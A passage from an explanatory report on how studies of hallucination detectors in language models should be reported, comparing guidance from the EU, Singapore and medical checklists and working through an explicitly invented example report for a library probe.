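In another footnote, it points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. Signing the Code is voluntary, and this requirement concerns severe risks such as cyberattacks, so it isn't a rule for reporting hallucination rates.

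Singapore's guidance covers hallucination more directly. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists it as one of four main risks to test for in applications built on language models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.0 of the guidance after more than 60 companies commented on it. The guidelines in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) are voluntary and cover how to test an application, not what developers must publish about the results.

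*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) contains one researcher's advice on reporting experiments. Gumaan recommends comparing the model with and without the mitigation, testing each component separately, using large enough samples, checking for losses in quality and describing the errors that remain. He also wants authors to report whether a mitigation makes the model refuse too often. His advice on experiments omits compute and base rates, and his suggestion to favour difficult questions would make the measured hallucination rate higher than in ordinary use.

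### What the documents leave out

In this table, "yes" means a document covers the subject directly, and "partly" means it covers a related subject or applies only to some studies.

| Document | Label validity | Benchmark selection | Base rate | Causal controls | Abstention | Compute | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
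| CHART | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| GUIDE-LLM | Yes | Optional | No | No | No | Optional | No |
| STARD-AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| NeurIPS and ACL | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| International Network | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Gumaan | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The STARD-AI row is based on the 2015 checklist and the summary of what STARD-AI added to it. DEAL is missing from the table because its public record doesn't list its items.

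None of the documents covers causal controls, probably because their authors had medical tests and finished applications in mind, not experiments on a model's activations. Researchers reporting a steering study can use the levels of causal evidence described earlier.

A "yes" doesn't guarantee enough detail either. Under TRIPOD-LLM, authors report how often annotators agreed, but not an LLM judge's sensitivity and specificity. They have to give the number of cases with and without the outcome only if they use patient data. They also explain why they used their data, and a separate checklist for abstracts covers "any selective use of data", but neither item clearly requires them to list datasets they tried and dropped. Chen and colleagues' criteria help with the gap on benchmarks, and Yona and colleagues' utility-error curve helps with the gap on abstention.

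### Detectors as diagnostic tests

The STARD-AI protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, describes how diagnostic studies usually compare a test with a reference standard, an accepted way of establishing who has the disease. A hallucination detection study has the same structure, with a detector as the test and checked labels as the reference standard.

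Medical researchers need separate studies to find out whether a test is accurate, whether it changes doctors' decisions and whether patients benefit. An accurate scan won't change treatment if the doctor would have prescribed the same drug anyway, and a change in treatment won't help if the new drug doesn't work. In the Nairobi trial, clinical errors fell, but the outcomes patients reported did not change significantly. An AUROC measures only how accurate a hallucination detector is. Researchers would need other studies to show that users reject more false answers because of its warnings, and that fewer people are harmed as a result.

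The comparison has limits. Diabetes changes little, so a laboratory test for it can stay useful for decades. A model update, however, can make an accuracy study of a probe out of date before anyone has studied how the probe affects users.

A detector may also share the errors of the model it checks, for example if both learned the same myth from the same web pages. Gumaan notes that a verification system is only as good as its knowledge. The problem is worse if the reference standard is an LLM judge that has learned the myth too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and 20 of those repeat myths that both the detector and the judge treat as true. The judge labels only the other 30 as hallucinated, and the detector flags 27 of them. The researchers would report a recall of 90%, although the detector caught only 54% of the false answers. Labels from people who check outside sources would reveal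 the difference.

### A model report

The report below describes an invented probe for a public library's enquiry desk, and a variant that steers the model along the probe's direction.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Answering factual questions in English. A librarian takes over when the model declines or the probe flags its answer. |
| Model and method | One fixed version of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Linear probe at layer 18, chosen on training data. |
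| Test data | 2,000 questions drawn at random from those the desk received in spring, plus 1,000 from an existing labelled set of legal questions. We chose both before testing and tried no others. |
| Labels | A hallucination is a definite answer that the library's reference works show to be false. Two librarians labelled every answer without seeing the probe's score (kappa 0.81), and a third settled disagreements. |
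| Base rate | The model declined 200 questions and got 240 of the other 1,800 wrong (13.3%). |
| Detection | AUROC 0.83 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.86), compared with 0.79 for output confidence and 0.61 for answer length. On the legal questions, 0.64. |
| Operating point | We set the threshold for 75% recall on separate data. On the test data, recall was 70%, precision was 35%, and the probe flagged 20% of correct answers. |
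| Steering | Same layer, with the strength chosen on separate data. A vector known to cause refusals raised declined questions from 200 to 720. |
| Overhead | Under 1 millisecond per answer, on a median of 1.8 seconds. Labelling took 220 hours. Librarians answer 480 more questions per 2,000, which takes 40 hours. |
| Not tested | Other languages, later versions of the model, the accuracy of librarians' answers, and effects on library users. |

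The report also gives the outcomes for all 2,000 library questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Passed to a librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,560 | 240 | 200 |
| Withholding the 480 flagged answers | 1,248 | 72 | 680 |
| Withholding the 480 least confident answers | 1,231 | 89 | 680 |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 1,548 | 236 | 216 |
| Steering along random directions (average) | 1,550 | 238 | 212 |

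Compared with no steering, steering along the probe's direction corrected 6 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong. When the researchers rephrased the 240 questions the model had got wrong, it could answer 90 of them, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the low number of corrections. Compared with steering along random directions, the probe's direction gave 2 fewer wrong answers, with a 95% interval from 9 fewer to 5 more. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that a reduction of at least 20 would matter.

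These results support one statement for each kind of claim:

- **Detection:** "On questions to this library, the probe flagged 70% of wrong answers, and 35% of the answers it flagged were wrong."
- **Causation:** "At this layer and strength, steering along the probe's direction probably reduced wrong answers by less than half a percentage point more than steering along random directions."
- **Mitigation:** "Withholding flagged answers cut wrong answers from 240 to 72 and right answers from 1,560 to 1,248. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.9 times as much harm as withholding a right one."

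The report should not claim, "Our probe locates the cause of hallucination and reduces it by 70%." The steering results give no evidence that the probe found a cause. The number of wrong answers that reach users falls by 70%, from 240 to 72, but the model still generates all 240. To stop 168 wrong answers, the system also withholds 312 right ones. As a share of the answers users receive from the model, errors fall by 59%, from 13.3% to 5.5%.

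### Do checklists improve reporting?

A small research group may not have the resources to produce a report like this. Most of the work is collecting the evidence. In the example, labelling takes 220 hours, while filling in the tables might take a day. The International Network says it is still an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

Reporting requirements could depend on what a paper claims. A group that claims only detection could leave out steering and effects on users. With seven hours for labelling, it can check 200 randomly chosen answers at two minutes each. If 20% of those contain hallucinations, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 15% to 26%, which is wide but still helps readers estimate the detector's precision. The group can also publish its outputs so that others can label more of them.

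Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The invented examples that accompany CHART show how a completed checklist can hide a problem. In the entry on incorrect responses, two surgeons think one piece of advice could have caused considerable harm, but in the next entry the researchers report finding no responses that might harm patients. The CHART Collaborative warns that its examples illustrate how to use the checklist and are not models of good research. Gallifant and colleagues similarly say that TRIPOD-LLM is not a tool for judging a study's quality.

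The evidence on whether checklists improve reporting is mixed. In *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) say that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them. A 2012 Cochrane review found that medical journals that endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, generally published more complete reports, though these journals may differ in other ways. Compliance is often poor, and *AI in Healthcare*, a summary of a review of medical AI guidelines, refers to findings that only a fraction of published studies fully follow good reporting practice.

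A randomised trial of a reporting checklist was less encouraging. In the IICARus trial, published in 2019, the journal PLOS ONE asked some authors submitting animal studies to complete a checklist with their papers. No paper in either group complied fully with the guidelines, and reporting clearly improved on only one item. Hallucination papers might respond differently, but the result suggests that journals shouldn't rely on a checklist that authors complete and no one verifies. Editors could instead require the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, along with the individual outputs and labels, so that reviewers can recalculate the results and check a sample of the labels.
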